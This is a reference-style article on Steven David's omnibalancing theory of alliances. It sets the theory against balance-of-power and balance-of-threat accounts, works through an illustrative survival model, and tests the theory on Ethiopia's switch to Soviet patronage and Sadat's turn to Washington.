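# Omnibalancing: Why Rulers Who Fear Domestic Rivals Align with Foreign Powers

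## Why states are expected to resist strong powers, and what weak regimes fear

Omnibalancing is a theory of how rulers choose their foreign partners. Steven David, an American political scientist, proposed it in 1991 to explain the behaviour of developing states. He argued that their leaders side with the outside power most likely to keep them in office against enemies at home and abroad. He meant the theory to correct the theory of the balance of power, which most scholars of international relations accepted as the explanation of how states take sides. Both theories concern alignment, which is security cooperation between states with or without a treaty. An alliance is a formal alignment.

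### The balance of power and the balance of threat

The older theory starts from what scholars call anarchy, the absence of any authority above states that can stop one from attacking another. Since no government can be sure of its neighbours' intentions, a state that wants to stay independent needs the means to defend itself. Building up those means against a strong or threatening state is called balancing. McCallion (2024), in *Grand strategy*, an explainer for the US think tank Defense Priorities, describes two forms. In internal balancing, a government turns more of its own wealth, technology and people into military strength. In external balancing, it looks for allies and tries to keep its rivals from finding any.

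McCallion cites the powers that tried to dominate Europe, including the Habsburgs, France under the Bourbons and Napoleon, and Germany in both world wars. Each eventually lost to a coalition whose members often had little in common except the enemy. Defense Priorities has a stake in the theory being right, because it wants Washington to leave more of the world's defence to local states, and that policy only works if those states balance without American prompting.

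Kenneth Waltz gave balance-of-power theory its best-known modern form in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He reasoned that security is a state's first aim, because a state that does not survive can pursue nothing else, and that power is only a means to security. A state choosing between two coalitions should therefore join the weaker one, because nobody could restrain the stronger one if it won. In Waltz's account, this pressure comes from the system of states, and the character of any particular government hardly matters.

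Stephen Walt revised one part of this view in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), arguing that states respond to threat, of which power is only one part. Schweller's *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994) lists the four components of threat that Walt used: a state's total power, its nearness, its capacity for attack, and how aggressive its intentions appear to others. Threat explains better than power alone why the coalitions against Germany in the two world wars grew far larger than they needed to be to match German strength. It also gives a state a reason to choose between two equally strong partners, by preferring the one it thinks is less dangerous. Walt tested the idea on alliances in the Middle East and Southwest Asia and found mostly balancing. Both are developing regions, where David later argued that the theory fails.

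### Joining the stronger side

Bandwagoning, the opposite of balancing, means joining the stronger or more threatening state instead of resisting it. Which of the two is more common matters a good deal for policy. If states tend to balance, conquest provokes opposition that outweighs its gains, and a great power can stay out of distant conflicts. If they tend to bandwagon, one defeat leads to another. Dean Acheson took the second view in 1947, when he warned the US cabinet that losing Greece to the Soviet Union would affect Turkey, Italy, France and all of Western Europe.

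Walt accepted that states sometimes bandwagon, and thought this most likely when the threatened state was too weak to affect the outcome, when it could find no allies, or when a war was nearly over. Other scholars, including the historian Paul Schroeder, found so many historical cases of bandwagoning that they called balancing the exception.

Schweller objects to Walt's definition of bandwagoning. Waltz had used the word for joining the stronger coalition, but Walt used it for aligning with the source of danger, which is closer to surrender. In ordinary speech, people climb on a bandwagon because they expect it to win and want a share of the gains. Walt acknowledged that motive but studied only states under threat, which left out governments seeking gain. Schweller's examples are Mussolini, who declared war on France in 1940 when Germany was winning, and Stalin, who was eager to enter the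 war against Japan in 1945. Neither was mainly seeking safety from the side he joined or the side he attacked. Schweller also describes a state that is caught between two coalitions it fears equally and joins the larger one to avoid being among the losers. He cites the Italians who went over to Austria early in the War of the Spanish Succession, after an Austrian army beat the French at Chiari.

The ruler of a weak regime may follow a strong state out of fear, but he may also follow one that has never threatened him, for what it will give him. Deborah Larson, one of Walt's critics, argued along these lines that bandwagoning can help a shaky government hold on to power, because the strong state stops backing subversion, sends economic help, and lends the government some of its prestige against domestic rivals.

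Schweller, himself a critic of Walt, thought Walt had the stronger argument in this exchange. A government with little legitimacy and poor institutions is a weak state by Walt's own measures, and Walt already expected weak states to bandwagon. I think the reply is fair, but it leaves a real difficulty.

A fragile regime may align with a strong power because it fears its own society or because it is too weak to resist, and the alignment looks the same in either case.

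### Failing to resist at all

Some states neither balance nor bandwagon when threatened, but do too little or act too late. Schweller's *Unanswered Threats* (2004) calls this underbalancing. The term covers governments that fail to recognise a dangerous threat, choose not to react, or react in "paltry and imprudent ways". The standard example is the democracies' slow response to Hitler, which Robert Kaufman blamed on the constraints of democratic politics. Walt replied that Hitler's intentions were unclear before the Munich agreement of 1938 and that the democracies responded vigorously after March 1939. If he is right, they were slow because they lacked information.

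In *Unanswered Threats*, the book version of his argument, Schweller names four domestic conditions that shape a state's response to a foreign danger: whether elites agree about the danger, whether they hold together, how cohesive the society is, and how vulnerable the government is to losing power. The last condition includes a ruler's fear of his own people. A government that doubts its hold on the population may not dare to demand the taxes and conscripts needed to resist a strong state. Resistance also takes a stronger army, which may be the institution best placed to remove the government. Schweller tested his account on Britain and France between the world wars, on France from 1877 to 1913, and on the war of 1864 to 1870 in which Paraguay fought Brazil, Argentina and Uruguay. Only the South American war resembles the situation of a weak developing state, so applying the account to such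 states relies more on its reasoning than on its cases.

### The country and the person who rules it

Waltz and Walt both treat the state as a single actor with a single interest in survival. Regime security is narrower, meaning the safety of the people who hold power. Ayoob's *The Security Problematic of the Third World* (1991) includes it by defining security in terms of threats that could bring down or seriously weaken a state's territorial structure, its institutions or the regime in charge of them. A famine or a foreign debt counts as a security threat only once it becomes a political danger to one of these.

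The interests of a country and its ruler often coincide, since an invader usually threatens both. They diverged in The Gambia in 1981, when a large section of the armed force rebelled and the government called in troops from Senegal, the much larger neighbour that surrounds the country on land. The rebellion failed, but Jackson and Rosberg (1982), in *Why Africa's Weak States Persist*, report that the episode left the government so insecure that it agreed to join Senegal in a confederation, Senegambia. Waltz would expect a government to guard its independence above all from a strong neighbour, but the Gambian government gave up some of its independence to Senegal and stayed in office.

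### Why the danger is at home

Ayoob argues that much of the insecurity in developing states comes from within their borders. He draws partly on a study he co-edited, which found that most of the Southeast Asian leaders it covered were preoccupied with internal threats. Foreign threats exist too, but he thinks they often become serious because a domestic conflict has spilled across a border or given a neighbour an opening.

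Ayoob attributes the weakness of postcolonial states to a lack of time. The states of western Europe took centuries to subdue local powers and win their subjects' loyalty, and many would-be states failed along the way. Postcolonial governments had three or four decades to do the same. They also began with borders that colonial officials had drawn for administrative convenience or in bargains between empires. One government could inherit several peoples who did not want to live together, and a border could split a single people between two states. These governments had little legitimacy from the start, meaning their subjects' acceptance of their right to rule, and governments that lack it tend to meet political challenges with force. Latin American states had a century's head start, but Ayoob thinks they gained little from it because their social structures kept legitimacy low.

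A state's age cannot fully explain how effective its government is. Jackson and Rosberg found the governments of Kenya and the Ivory Coast much more effective than those of Uganda and Ghana, although the four states were about the same age. They attributed the decline of Uganda and Ghana to the lack of a capable ruling class.

Many African governments banned rival parties and restricted political liberties, which Jackson and Rosberg attribute at least in part to fear that political competition would become ethnic. The governments had reason for this fear, since ethnic division was a major factor in civil war or extreme disorder in ten African territories between 1956 and 1982, including Sudan and Angola. But exclusion made matters worse, because groups with no lawful route to power had more reason to seek it unlawfully.

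The army is the most awkward domestic threat because a ruler needs it against the others. Ayoob cites Nicole Ball's figures for twenty developing countries between 1951 and 1979. In all of them except Iran under the Shah, running costs, chiefly soldiers' pay, exceeded spending on weapons and other capital items. Ball links this to the armies' role in keeping order at home. Soldiers whose main task is internal control are already close to the seat of power. Jackson and Rosberg judge that African rulers feared the military more than any other domestic opponent. Military rulers were vulnerable too, and Yakubu Gowon of Nigeria, himself a general, was overthrown in a coup in 1975.

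The number of coups gives an idea of the risk. David counted at least 183 successful and 174 failed coups in the Third World between 1945 and mid-1985, or nearly nine attempts a year. He used "Third World" to mean every country except the United States, the Soviet Union, Canada, Japan, Australia, New Zealand, South Africa, China and the states of Europe. Foreigners played a significant part in backing or helping to put down slightly over 10 percent of the coups. The true share may be higher because covert help is easy to miss, but the figure suggests that most coups were domestic.

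Coups still happen. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies between 1945 and early 2026. These totals cover every country and include plots that were never carried out, so subtracting David's figures from them would not give a count for the years since 1985. The political scientists Powell and Thyne keep a separate list that includes only overt attempts by soldiers or other members of the state elite to unseat the sitting executive. They provisionally added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026.

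The country itself, by contrast, was fairly safe, at least in Africa. Jackson and Rosberg counted more than 41 successful coups in 22 African states between 1958 and the summer of 1981. In the same decades no African state disappeared or lost territory by force, although several governments had lost control of large parts of their land. International recognition protected these states. The Organization of African Unity, which African governments founded in 1963, accepted the colonial frontiers because nearly every member had a region that might want to leave. Most other states refused to recognise breakaway governments such as Biafra in Nigeria. Recognition gave rulers much less protection. When Tanzania's army invaded Uganda in 1979, it overthrew Idi Amin, but Uganda kept its borders.

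The protection has limits. Eritrea and South Sudan have since become independent after long wars, though each had the consent of the government it left. Outside Africa, Iraq seized all of Kuwait in 1990, and it took a war to reverse the conquest. Pakistan's rulers faced both kinds of danger at once in 1971, when the east of the country tried to secede and India went to war on the secessionists' side. Pakistan lost its eastern half, which became Bangladesh, despite having a superpower ally.

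## How a threatened ruler chooses a foreign ally

General Yahya Khan, Pakistan's military ruler, lost office within days of the country losing its eastern half in December 1971. Keeping the east would have served both him and Pakistan. Steven David's theory covers such cases, but it matters most when a ruler's interests differ from his country's, because David expects the ruler to follow his own interests.

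### David's premises

David asks what a state's leader will do, whereas Waltz and Walt ask what the state will do. *The Balance of Power System of the Middle East* (Selján 2020), a literature review, gives practical reasons for focusing on the leader. Most developing states in the Middle East have authoritarian governments, so one person or a narrow elite usually makes foreign policy. The state itself may be little more than the group that holds the capital.

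The leader wants above all to stay in power. Politicians everywhere want this, but David thinks the wish is stronger where losing office often means losing one's life. A defeated prime minister in a stable democracy can go into opposition and try again, whereas a dictator who expects execution or prison has reason to accept much greater losses to stay in office, especially if they fall mostly on his country.

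A ruler's enemies may be at home or abroad, and David thinks that in developing countries those at home are far more likely to remove him. The two groups can also work together. Rebels and plotters look for foreign help, as the ruler does, and foreign governments often give it because backing one side in a domestic struggle can affect who governs the country.

A ruler with several enemies and limited means cannot fight all of them. David expects him to appease his secondary adversaries by making concessions, so that he can concentrate on the one most likely to bring him down. A neighbouring state may be a secondary adversary even if its army is stronger than the ruler's, because his own officers may be much more likely to use force against him.

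A threatened ruler aligns with the outside power that he thinks is most likely to do what is necessary to keep him in office. He may want weapons to use against rebels, money to pay his soldiers, or warning of a plot. He may also want a foreign government to stop helping his opponents. Ideology matters little to his choice. David's two main cases were Ethiopia, which switched to the Soviet side, and Egypt, which left it. He explained both as decisions by leaders protecting themselves.

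Some of these predictions differ from those of balance-of-power theory. A ruler in serious trouble at home may ally with a state that endangers his country. He may change sides even when the distribution of power among states has not changed, because a rebellion has grown or his patron, the stronger state that protects him, has reduced its help. He may also keep an alliance that harms the country as long as it is useful to him.

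A threatened ruler has much more bargaining power when patrons compete than when he has only one possible patron. Nakamura (2011), in *Who Protects Me from Whom?*, a statistical study based on David's theory, notes that leaders during the Cold War could play one superpower off against the other to get assistance.

### What David keeps from realism

Balance-of-power theory belongs to realism, the school that explains international politics by the pursuit of power and security under anarchy. David wanted to correct realism and kept most of its assumptions. In his theory, rulers calculate rationally, put survival first, and resist threats. A president who makes concessions to a neighbour so that he can fight rebels is still balancing, but against an enemy inside his borders.

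David drops the assumption that the state acts as one, along with Waltz's contrast between anarchy among states and the order that a government keeps within them. The contrast suits a country whose courts and police can protect a president from his opponents, but it poorly describes one whose army has removed several presidents in a row. In that second kind of country, no higher authority can restrain the ruler and his rivals, so the ruler has to find his own protection, much as a state does under anarchy. David can therefore apply realist reasoning to domestic politics.

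Treating the leader instead of the state as the decision-maker repeats the original problem on a smaller scale, because few leaders decide entirely alone and the officers around them have their own interests. If a patron sends weapons and training to a ruler's army, the aid helps him against rebels but also strengthens the people best placed to overthrow him, and they could keep the patron after doing so. An alliance can therefore protect a regime without protecting its leader. David's reasoning is clearest for personal dictatorships, where the regime and its leader are hardest to separate.

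### Appeasement and bandwagoning

An omnibalancing ruler who appeases a foreign enemy gives in to a lesser danger, which frees money and soldiers for use against the greater one. From outside, this looks much like bandwagoning, but a bandwagoning state, in Walt's sense, gives in to the main danger it faces.

A president might face a strong neighbour that claims one of his provinces and an insurgency that is approaching his capital. He could sign a treaty granting the neighbour a military base and move the border garrison to the capital. Observers could see the same treaty as a weak state submitting to a strong one, or as a ruler preparing to fight his main enemy, the insurgents.

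The president's later conduct should help show why he submitted to the neighbour. If he did so because his country was weak, he should stay close to the neighbour for as long as it remains stronger. If he wanted the garrison, he should become less accommodating once he has beaten the insurgents, even though the neighbour is as strong as before. The treaty's terms are also evidence of his motive. If he feared invasion, he would want a promise not to attack, but if he feared insurgents, he would want the neighbour to close their camps or train his police.

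### A model of the choice

The following model is this reference's own illustration, and all its numbers are invented. Let *h* be the yearly risk that enemies at home remove the ruler, and let *f* be the yearly risk that he falls to an enemy abroad. If the two risks are independent, his chance of lasting the year is

(1 − *h*)(1 − *f*).

A strong power wants the ruler on its side. If he resists, he faces a risk of 15% at home (*h*) and 2% abroad (*f*), so his chance of survival is 0.85 × 0.98, or 83.3%. If he sides with the power, it helps him against his domestic enemies and halves *h* to 7.5%. But he now depends on a state that may turn on him, and the alignment makes him new foreign enemies, so *f* rises to 5%. His chance of survival becomes 0.925 × 0.95, or 87.9%, so he is safer siding with the power.

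A ruler with little to fear at home should choose differently. If *h* is 3%, resisting gives him 95.1% and siding gives him 93.6%.

The switching point is the value of *h* at which the two choices are equally good:

0.98(1 − *h*) = 0.95(1 − *h*/2)

0.98 − 0.98*h* = 0.95 − 0.475*h*

0.03 = 0.505*h*

*h* ≈ 5.9%

| Yearly risk at home if he resists | Survival if he resists | Survival if he sides with the strong power |
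|---|---|---|
| 3% | 95.1% | 93.6% |
| 5.9% | 92.2% | 92.2% |
| 15% | 83.3% | 87.9% |

The answer is close to 6% because, when both risks are small, the total risk is nearly their sum. Siding therefore lowers the total risk if it cuts the domestic risk by more than it adds to the foreign one. Here it adds three percentage points to the foreign risk and halves the domestic risk, *h*, so *h* has to exceed about 6%.

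A difference of a few points a year adds up. If the risks stayed constant, the ruler with *h* at 15% would have a 40% chance of lasting five years by resisting and a 52% chance by siding. His subjects might see the bargain differently, since it more than doubles the danger from abroad and an invasion would harm them too. They gain nothing from his safety at home unless they prefer him to whoever would replace him.

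The switching point depends heavily on how much the patron can reduce *h*. If siding cuts *h* by only a fifth, the point rises from 5.9% to 13.6%. If siding does not reduce *h* at all, the ruler should never side with the strong power, however high his risk at home. An unpopular patron could make his position at home worse. The foreign risk also matters. If siding halves *h* but raises *f* to 10%, the switching point is 15.1%, so a ruler who faces a 15% risk at home should resist, by a narrow margin.

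Rulers can also reduce *h* without a patron, but the methods have drawbacks. *Why monarchies persist* (2010) examines how absolute monarchs use divide-and-rule, setting groups against one another so that they cannot combine against the ruler. This makes the ruler safer at home but less able to cope with stronger and more centralised neighbours. The article calls managing this trade-off a two-level game of omnibalancing.

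Divide-and-rule may also explain some alliances that seem to respond only to foreign threats. Suppose a king who fears a coup splits his army into rival forces. The army can no longer defend the border, so he asks a great power to do it. The treaty is directed against a foreign enemy, but the king needs it because he weakened his army to protect himself from his own officers.

### Could any evidence count against the theory?

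The most damaging criticism of omnibalancing is that it can fit any result. A supporter can say that a ruler's main enemies were at home if he joins a strong power, or abroad if he resists it. In the model, an analyst can likewise assume that *h* was above 5.9% when the ruler sides with the strong power, and that *h* was lower or the patron had little to offer when he resists.

Nobody can observe *h* directly, because plotters hide their plans and rulers have reason to hide their fears. Measuring the risk after the alliance begins can mislead, because the patron may already have reduced it. The ruler in the example faced a 15% risk before he sided with the strong power and a 7.5% risk afterwards. A researcher who saw only the later figure might conclude that fairly secure rulers look for patrons.

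Loose use of the term adds to the difficulty. The Fiker Institute (2026), a think tank in the United Arab Emirates, applies omnibalancing to the Gulf monarchies during the war on Iran. It takes the theory to assume that foreign alignments and challengers, together with domestic pressures, shape how governments judge threats, a claim so broad that few would dispute it and hardly any event could contradict it. For these states, it considers the most important pressures to be regional rivalries and the Gulf's security arrangements, which rest on US commitments. It ties those arrangements to the monarchies' internal stability, but its emphasis is far from David's claim that a leader's domestic enemies usually come first.

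To test David's claim, a researcher would have to rank the threats before looking at the alignment. The ranking could use information available at the time, such as recent coup attempts, the territory that rebels held, and where the ruler stationed his most reliable troops. Any of these findings would then count against the theory:

- Rulers in serious danger at home align with strong powers no more often than secure rulers of equally weak countries.
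- Alignments change when foreign dangers change, but not when domestic ones grow or fade.
- Rulers regularly pass over the power that offers the most help against their domestic enemies, and no foreign danger explains the choice.
- Their private papers show them choosing allies to defend the country, with little thought for their own position.

Nakamura partly provides such a test by turning David's theory into nine hypotheses that data could contradict. Four concern forming alliances, and two of these predict that leaders in developing countries will tend to form alliances when they face domestic political threats, such as rebellions and demonstrations, or revolutionary ones, such as coups and assassination attempts. The other five concern survival in office, including predictions that a leader with an ally, or with US military or economic aid, has a lower risk of losing power.

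Nakamura's hypothesis about foreign threats is much weaker. It is that leaders "do not necessarily form alliances" when they face external threats, which would be true even if most of them did. A stricter version would be that a domestic threat makes an alliance more likely than an equally severe foreign threat does. But that version raises the ranking problem again, because the researcher has to decide how many riots are as dangerous as one border clash.

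David's defenders can fairly reply that the older theories are no easier to refute. Walt's measure of threat includes how aggressive a state's intentions appear, and historians often judge those intentions after they know what the state did. A theorist who expects balancing can also explain its absence as underbalancing. But these problems don't make David's theory any easier to refute.

A stronger defence points to cases that the older theories got wrong. *Honoring F. Gregory Gause, III’s scholarship at an Age of Upheaval* (2026) assesses the work of F. Gregory Gause, a political scientist who explains alliances in the Persian Gulf in terms of regime survival. The essay credits his approach with explaining alliance choices by Jordan, Syria and Saudi Arabia between 1971 and 1991 that otherwise seem counterintuitive. Such cases support a theory more strongly than choices every theory would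 predict. But Gause already knew the outcomes of the decisions he was explaining, and a better test would be to predict a surprising alignment before it happens.

Selján's caution seems about right. In 2020 he knew of no study confirming that omnibalancing holds across the developing states of the Middle East, and he thought only a detailed analysis of their alignments could confirm it. He still considered it a better guide to foreign policy in a region of proxy wars and interventions, or at least a useful additional explanation.

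### Rebels with foreign backers

In a proxy war, where a foreign government pays and arms a rebellion, it is not obvious that the rebellion is a domestic threat. Nakamura's categories would count it as one, because they limit external threats to military attack by foreign adversaries. A follower of Walt could reply that the real threat is the foreign government, which is using the rebels against the ruler. On that view, a ruler who makes peace with the foreign government is bandwagoning, and David's theory adds nothing.

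The two readings also give the same result in the model. Suppose that half of the ruler's 15% risk at home comes from rebels whom the strong power supports. Siding with it ends the support and brings *h* down to 7.5%. A patron that had never backed any rebels might produce the same reduction by sending the ruler advisers and money. His chance of survival is 87.9% whether he has given in to the power that was endangering him or found help against enemies his patron had nothing to do with.

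A strong power that can stir up rebellion can also put pressure on a ruler who is safe at home. Suppose that if the ruler whose *h* is 3% resisted, the power would arm his opponents and raise *h* to 8%. His chance of surviving by resisting would fall from 95.1% to 90.2%, below the 93.6% he would have by siding with the power. He would therefore side with it, although he had no serious domestic enemies to begin with.

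In *The International Relations of the Persian Gulf*, Gause explains why Gulf rulers fear what a neighbour may stir up among their subjects as well as what its army may do. Many people in the Gulf share an Arab, Kurdish, Sunni or Shia identity with people across the border, and an ambitious ruler can appeal to them directly, bypassing their own governments. Gause thinks Gulf rulers judge threats mainly by the danger to their regimes, though he does not claim that they ignore the balance of power. His account suggests a way to rank foreign threats before a crisis, by asking which states can mobilise a ruler's own population. A weaker neighbour with many sympathisers inside the country could then rank as a greater threat than a stronger one with none.

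One way to classify a rebellion is by whether it would survive without foreign money. If it would, the threat is mainly domestic, and if not, mainly foreign. The answer may be unclear even to the people involved. Samora Machel, the president of Mozambique, faced this problem with Renamo, a rebel movement that Rhodesian intelligence had helped to create and that South Africa later supported. In 1984 he appeased a foreign enemy to deal with a domestic one by signing the Nkomati Accord, in which Mozambique and South Africa's apartheid government each promised to stop backing the other's armed opponents.

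South Africa kept helping Renamo, and the war lasted until 1992. Two years later Renamo won more than a third of the vote in Mozambique's first multiparty parliamentary election. Foreign governments had helped create Renamo, but by then it clearly also had Mozambican supporters.

Whether a foreign-backed rebellion counts as a domestic or a foreign threat matters less to David than to his critics, because he counts every threat to the ruler, wherever it comes from. The objection therefore leaves his definition intact but weakens part of his argument against Walt. If most dangerous rebellions depended on foreign backers, a theory of foreign threats that took subversion seriously would explain much of what David's theory explains. The two theories would still differ on David's claim that rulers put their own survival before their country's.

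### Strong states and democracies

David presented omnibalancing as a theory of the Third World. It assumes leaders who are weak and illegitimate and for whom the stakes of domestic politics are high. Selján notes that developing countries differ in how far they share these features. Some governments outside the Third World have had them too, including several that emerged from the Soviet Union in 1991, the year David's article appeared.

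The political scientist Taylor Fravel argued in 2005 that regime insecurity explains why China's leaders compromised in territorial disputes. According to Fravel, they were more willing to make concessions to neighbours when they faced unrest at home. This closely matches David's account of appeasing a secondary adversary, although China falls outside his definition of the Third World. But territorial concessions are not the same as choosing a foreign protector, which a large country can do without more easily than a small one.

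In the model, a strong state with a secure government has a low *h* and resists, as Waltz would expect. Waltz's prediction is therefore a special case of David's that applies to countries whose rulers have little to fear at home. How widely that special case applies is disputed.

Stutheit's doctoral dissertation, *Omnibalancing for all* (Auburn University, 2024), updates the theory for the period after the Cold War. Its three prerequisites are an internal threat to the leader's hold on power, an external threat to the state, and limited resources. A leader in this position should appease the secondary threats and concentrate on the internal one, because he lacks the resources to fight both. Stutheit writes mainly about less developed states, but the conditions could in principle apply to any country. The dissertation covers economically motivated strategic partnerships as well as military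 alliances.

His cases cover each leader's perception of a threat from China, his resources, and whether he faces a threat at home. This design is sensible because it could separate leaders who fear their own societies from those whose countries are too weak to resist China. If leaders with similar resources and a similar fear of China behaved the same way with or without domestic enemies, omnibalancing would have failed as an explanation. The condition about resources needs a clear threshold, though, since every government has limited resources.

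The simple model goes wrong for democracies because it treats all losses of office as equally bad. An elected leader may face a much higher yearly risk of losing office than a dictator does, so the model wrongly implies that he should be eager for a foreign protector. Suppose that a prime minister would suffer only a tenth as much from losing an election as from defeat by a foreign power. By the rough method above, the switching point rises from 6% to about 60% a year, so he would resist the strong power even if he had an even chance of losing an election that year. David's premise about the stakes of domestic politics is therefore essential. A foreign government would also find it hard to halve a prime minister's risk of losing an election.

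Daniel Drezner, an American scholar of international politics, applies the term to the United States in *How Much Omnibalancing Will There Be in 2024?* He uses it for a country so divided that "domestic actors prefer to ally with foreign actors" to keep or win power. This definition is wider than David's, since it includes an opposition party as well as a ruler. Drezner had been suggesting since 2017 that polarisation might lead some Democrats or Republicans to seek foreign favour against the other party. He also thought the distance between the parties gave foreign leaders a reason to help or harm a particular candidate.

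Before the 2024 election, Drezner considered two possibilities. One was that Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, might prolong the war in Gaza to weaken President Biden and help Donald Trump. Drezner graded this "doubtful" because Trump might not be a better partner and Netanyahu might not stay in office until the election, although he did. The idea also reverses David's argument, because a foreign leader would be intervening in a great power's politics.

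The other possibility was that Republicans in Congress would hold up aid to Ukraine so that any Ukrainian collapse would happen while Biden was president. Drezner did not know whether they would, but he called their choice an excellent test of whether they put party above national security. Congress approved the aid in April 2024, with 101 House Republicans in favour and 112 against. Some of those 112 opposed the spending on its merits, so it is unclear how many were thinking of the election. Any who voted against the aid for purely partisan reasons would not have been relying on a foreign protector, and the worst they risked was losing an election.

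## Ethiopia, Egypt, the Gulf and the former Soviet states: the case evidence

Other scholars have extended David's argument from Ethiopia and Egypt to the Gulf monarchies, Jordan, the former Soviet republics and China. Most of the rulers in these cases faced dangerous enemies at home and abroad at the same time, so their choice of partner often fits several theories. The order of events helps distinguish between the theories, because a threat cannot explain an alignment that began before it. Evidence of how the ruler used his partner's weapons and money also helps.

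### Ethiopia's change of patron

For two decades Ethiopia was the closest American partner in sub-Saharan Africa. Emperor Haile Selassie let the United States run a communications station at Asmara, in the northern province of Eritrea, and received weapons and training in return. In September 1974 the Derg, a committee of soldiers, overthrew him. Mengistu Haile Mariam, one of its members, took sole control in February 1977 after his men killed the committee's chairman.

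Mengistu's position was precarious. Two guerrilla movements were winning a war for Eritrean independence. In the capital, Addis Ababa, gunmen from a rival Marxist party were killing officials and had wounded Mengistu in September 1976. Other officers wanted his job. Somalia, which the Soviet Union was arming, claimed the Ogaden, an Ethiopian region where most people were Somali.

The Derg signed a secret arms deal with Moscow in December 1976, although a government that feared Somalia above all had an obvious reason to stay with Washington. The Carter administration cut military aid in February 1977, citing human rights abuses. In April Mengistu closed the Asmara station and most other American offices, and in May he went to Moscow to sign further agreements.

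David explains Mengistu's switch from Washington to Moscow by what each superpower would do for him against his domestic enemies. Washington objected to how he treated them, while Moscow raised no such objection and could send more weapons. Many specialists thought Mengistu could not survive without a satisfactory outcome in Eritrea, and David found wide agreement among them that he was driven by survival rather than Marxism. His later conduct supports this, since he retreated from Marxism-Leninism and restored military ties with Israel when Soviet help dwindled at the end of the 1980s.

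The Somali invasion explains the size of the Soviet effort, but it cannot by itself explain the switch, which came before Somalia's regular army crossed the border in July 1977. From November, Moscow flew in about a billion dollars' worth of weapons, and some 15,000 Cuban troops joined the fighting. The Somali army withdrew in March 1978.

A better version of the foreign explanation is that Ethiopia hoped to disarm Somalia by winning over its arms supplier. Somali-backed guerrillas were already fighting in the Ogaden before Mengistu went to Moscow, and Somalia's claim to the region was as old as the Somali state. Moscow did stop its deliveries to Somalia. Walt's article *Testing theories of alliance formation* does not include Ethiopia among its cases. *Explaining Ethiopia's Alliance Behavior* (2007), a blog essay, tests two realist theories on the switch and concludes that both explain it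 in the same way. If so, the case does little to help choose between them.

Events after Somalia's defeat favour David's argument. The main foreign danger had receded, yet Mengistu moved closer to Moscow. He signed a friendship treaty in November 1978 and used Soviet weapons to retake most of the Eritrean towns.

Eritrea is ambiguous evidence, however, because it contained Ethiopia's entire coastline, and even a government secure in power would probably have fought to keep it. The threats to Mengistu but not to Ethiopia came from gunmen in the capital and from his fellow officers. He killed or jailed most of these opponents in 1977 and 1978, largely with his own militias and security men. The case clearly shows that a ruler may change patrons to fight an internal war, but less clearly that Mengistu put himself before his country.

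Moscow had its own reasons to accept the bargain. *The Horn of Africa and Arabia* (Korn, Samatar and colleagues, 1990) describes it as trading a foothold in Somalia for a much larger one in Ethiopia. Richard Remnek, one of the contributors, explains that the region mattered to Soviet planners because the Red Sea lay on the shortest year-round sea route between the Soviet Union's European and Pacific ports. The route around the Cape took about 18 more days. Arab leaders meeting in Yemen in March 1977 had raised the idea of making the Red Sea an "Arab Lake", and Remnek thinks Moscow feared that an independent Eritrea would fall under Arab influence and help to restrict shipping. Moscow therefore wanted Mengistu to win the war in Eritrea, which mattered most to him.

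### Egypt's move to Washington

Anwar Sadat became president of Egypt in 1970. Israel had held the Sinai peninsula for three years, and the Soviet Union was supplying Egypt's army. In May 1971 he jailed a group of senior rivals, several of them close to Moscow. Two weeks later he signed a friendship treaty with the Soviet Union. He expelled most Soviet military advisers in July 1972, went to war with Israel in October 1973, and then turned to Washington. He cancelled the Soviet treaty in 1976 and made peace with Israel in 1979.

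On David's reading, Sadat changed sides because the United States could do more to keep him in office. Egypt's economy was failing, students and workers were protesting, and Sadat suspected Moscow of backing his opponents. The United States could offer money and food and had no Egyptian faction of its own to put in his place. The most dramatic sign of domestic danger came in January 1977, when riots over cuts to food subsidies led the government to call in the army and restore the subsidies. Sadat had already changed sides by then. The riots can help explain why he kept the American alignment and hurried toward peace, but an explanation of the original move has to rest on the earlier discontent.

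The rival reading explains Sadat's turn to the United States by the conflict with Israel. Sadat wanted the Sinai back, and only the United States had enough influence over Israel to get it returned. Hafez Ismail, Sadat's national security adviser, told the political scientist Michael Barnett in 1991 that Sadat had expelled the Soviet advisers to signal to the Americans that he was ready to reopen talks. Israel completed its withdrawal from the Sinai in 1982. On this account, Egypt pursued an ordinary national interest, and a president who was secure at home could have done the same.

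Peace with Israel also made Sadat less safe in some ways. Egypt lost its seat in the Arab League and much of its Arab aid, and the peace enraged Islamists, some of whom killed him in October 1981. A ruler thinking only of his domestic enemies might have avoided making peace. David's defenders can answer that Israel's occupation of the Sinai was itself a domestic danger. *Unity in Action* criticises Walt for understating ideology and so missing how central the dispute with Israel was to the region's politics. The point also applies inside Egypt, where people judged their military government by its failure against Israel. In 1972 a group of officers planned to arrest Sadat and other leaders, a plot that Egypt's chief of staff blamed on the long wait without war or peace. Sadat could therefore have wanted the Sinai back both for Egypt and for his own security.

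### Foreign weapons in place of taxes

A ruler may also need a foreign patron because he is afraid to ask his own people for the means of defence. Barnett and Levy (1991) describe this mechanism in *Domestic sources of alliances and alignments*, a study of Egypt between 1962 and 1973. In their account, a government facing a real foreign enemy needs more soldiers, weapons and money, which it can raise at home or obtain from an ally.

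Raising resources for defense at home carries the political risks that Schweller saw in taxes, conscription and a stronger army. An ally's help avoids much of this risk, although the ally may want military bases or a say in policy. The more a government fears its own society, the more willing it should be to give up some independence instead of raising taxes.

David expects a ruler to use his patron against domestic enemies. Barnett and Levy's ruler may use all the help against a foreign army, but his fear of his own people determines how he pays for defence. The two arguments overlap, because Barnett and Levy also say that alliances supply resources for use at home. If a ruler has no serious foreign enemy but fears a coup, David still expects him to want a patron, whereas Barnett and Levy's argument gives him much less reason to seek one.

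Soviet aid appealed to Egypt's leaders because it let them arm the country without a noticeable new tax. Egypt lost about 80 percent of its weapons in the 1967 war, and the Soviet Union replaced them free of charge. It usually sold Egypt other weapons at half the list price and let it repay over 10 to 15 years, in Egyptian currency, at about 2.5 percent interest. If Egypt repaid in equal yearly instalments, weapons with a list price of $100 million would cost it between $4 million and $5.7 million a year.

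The Soviet Union and other suppliers sent Egypt about $424 million worth of weapons from 1963 to 1966 and about $2.2 billion from 1967 to 1973, roughly tripling the yearly average. Oil-rich Arab states also gave money. Barnett and Levy warn that the figures are poor, partly because Egypt spread its defence spending across three budgets and most of the emergency budget is missing.

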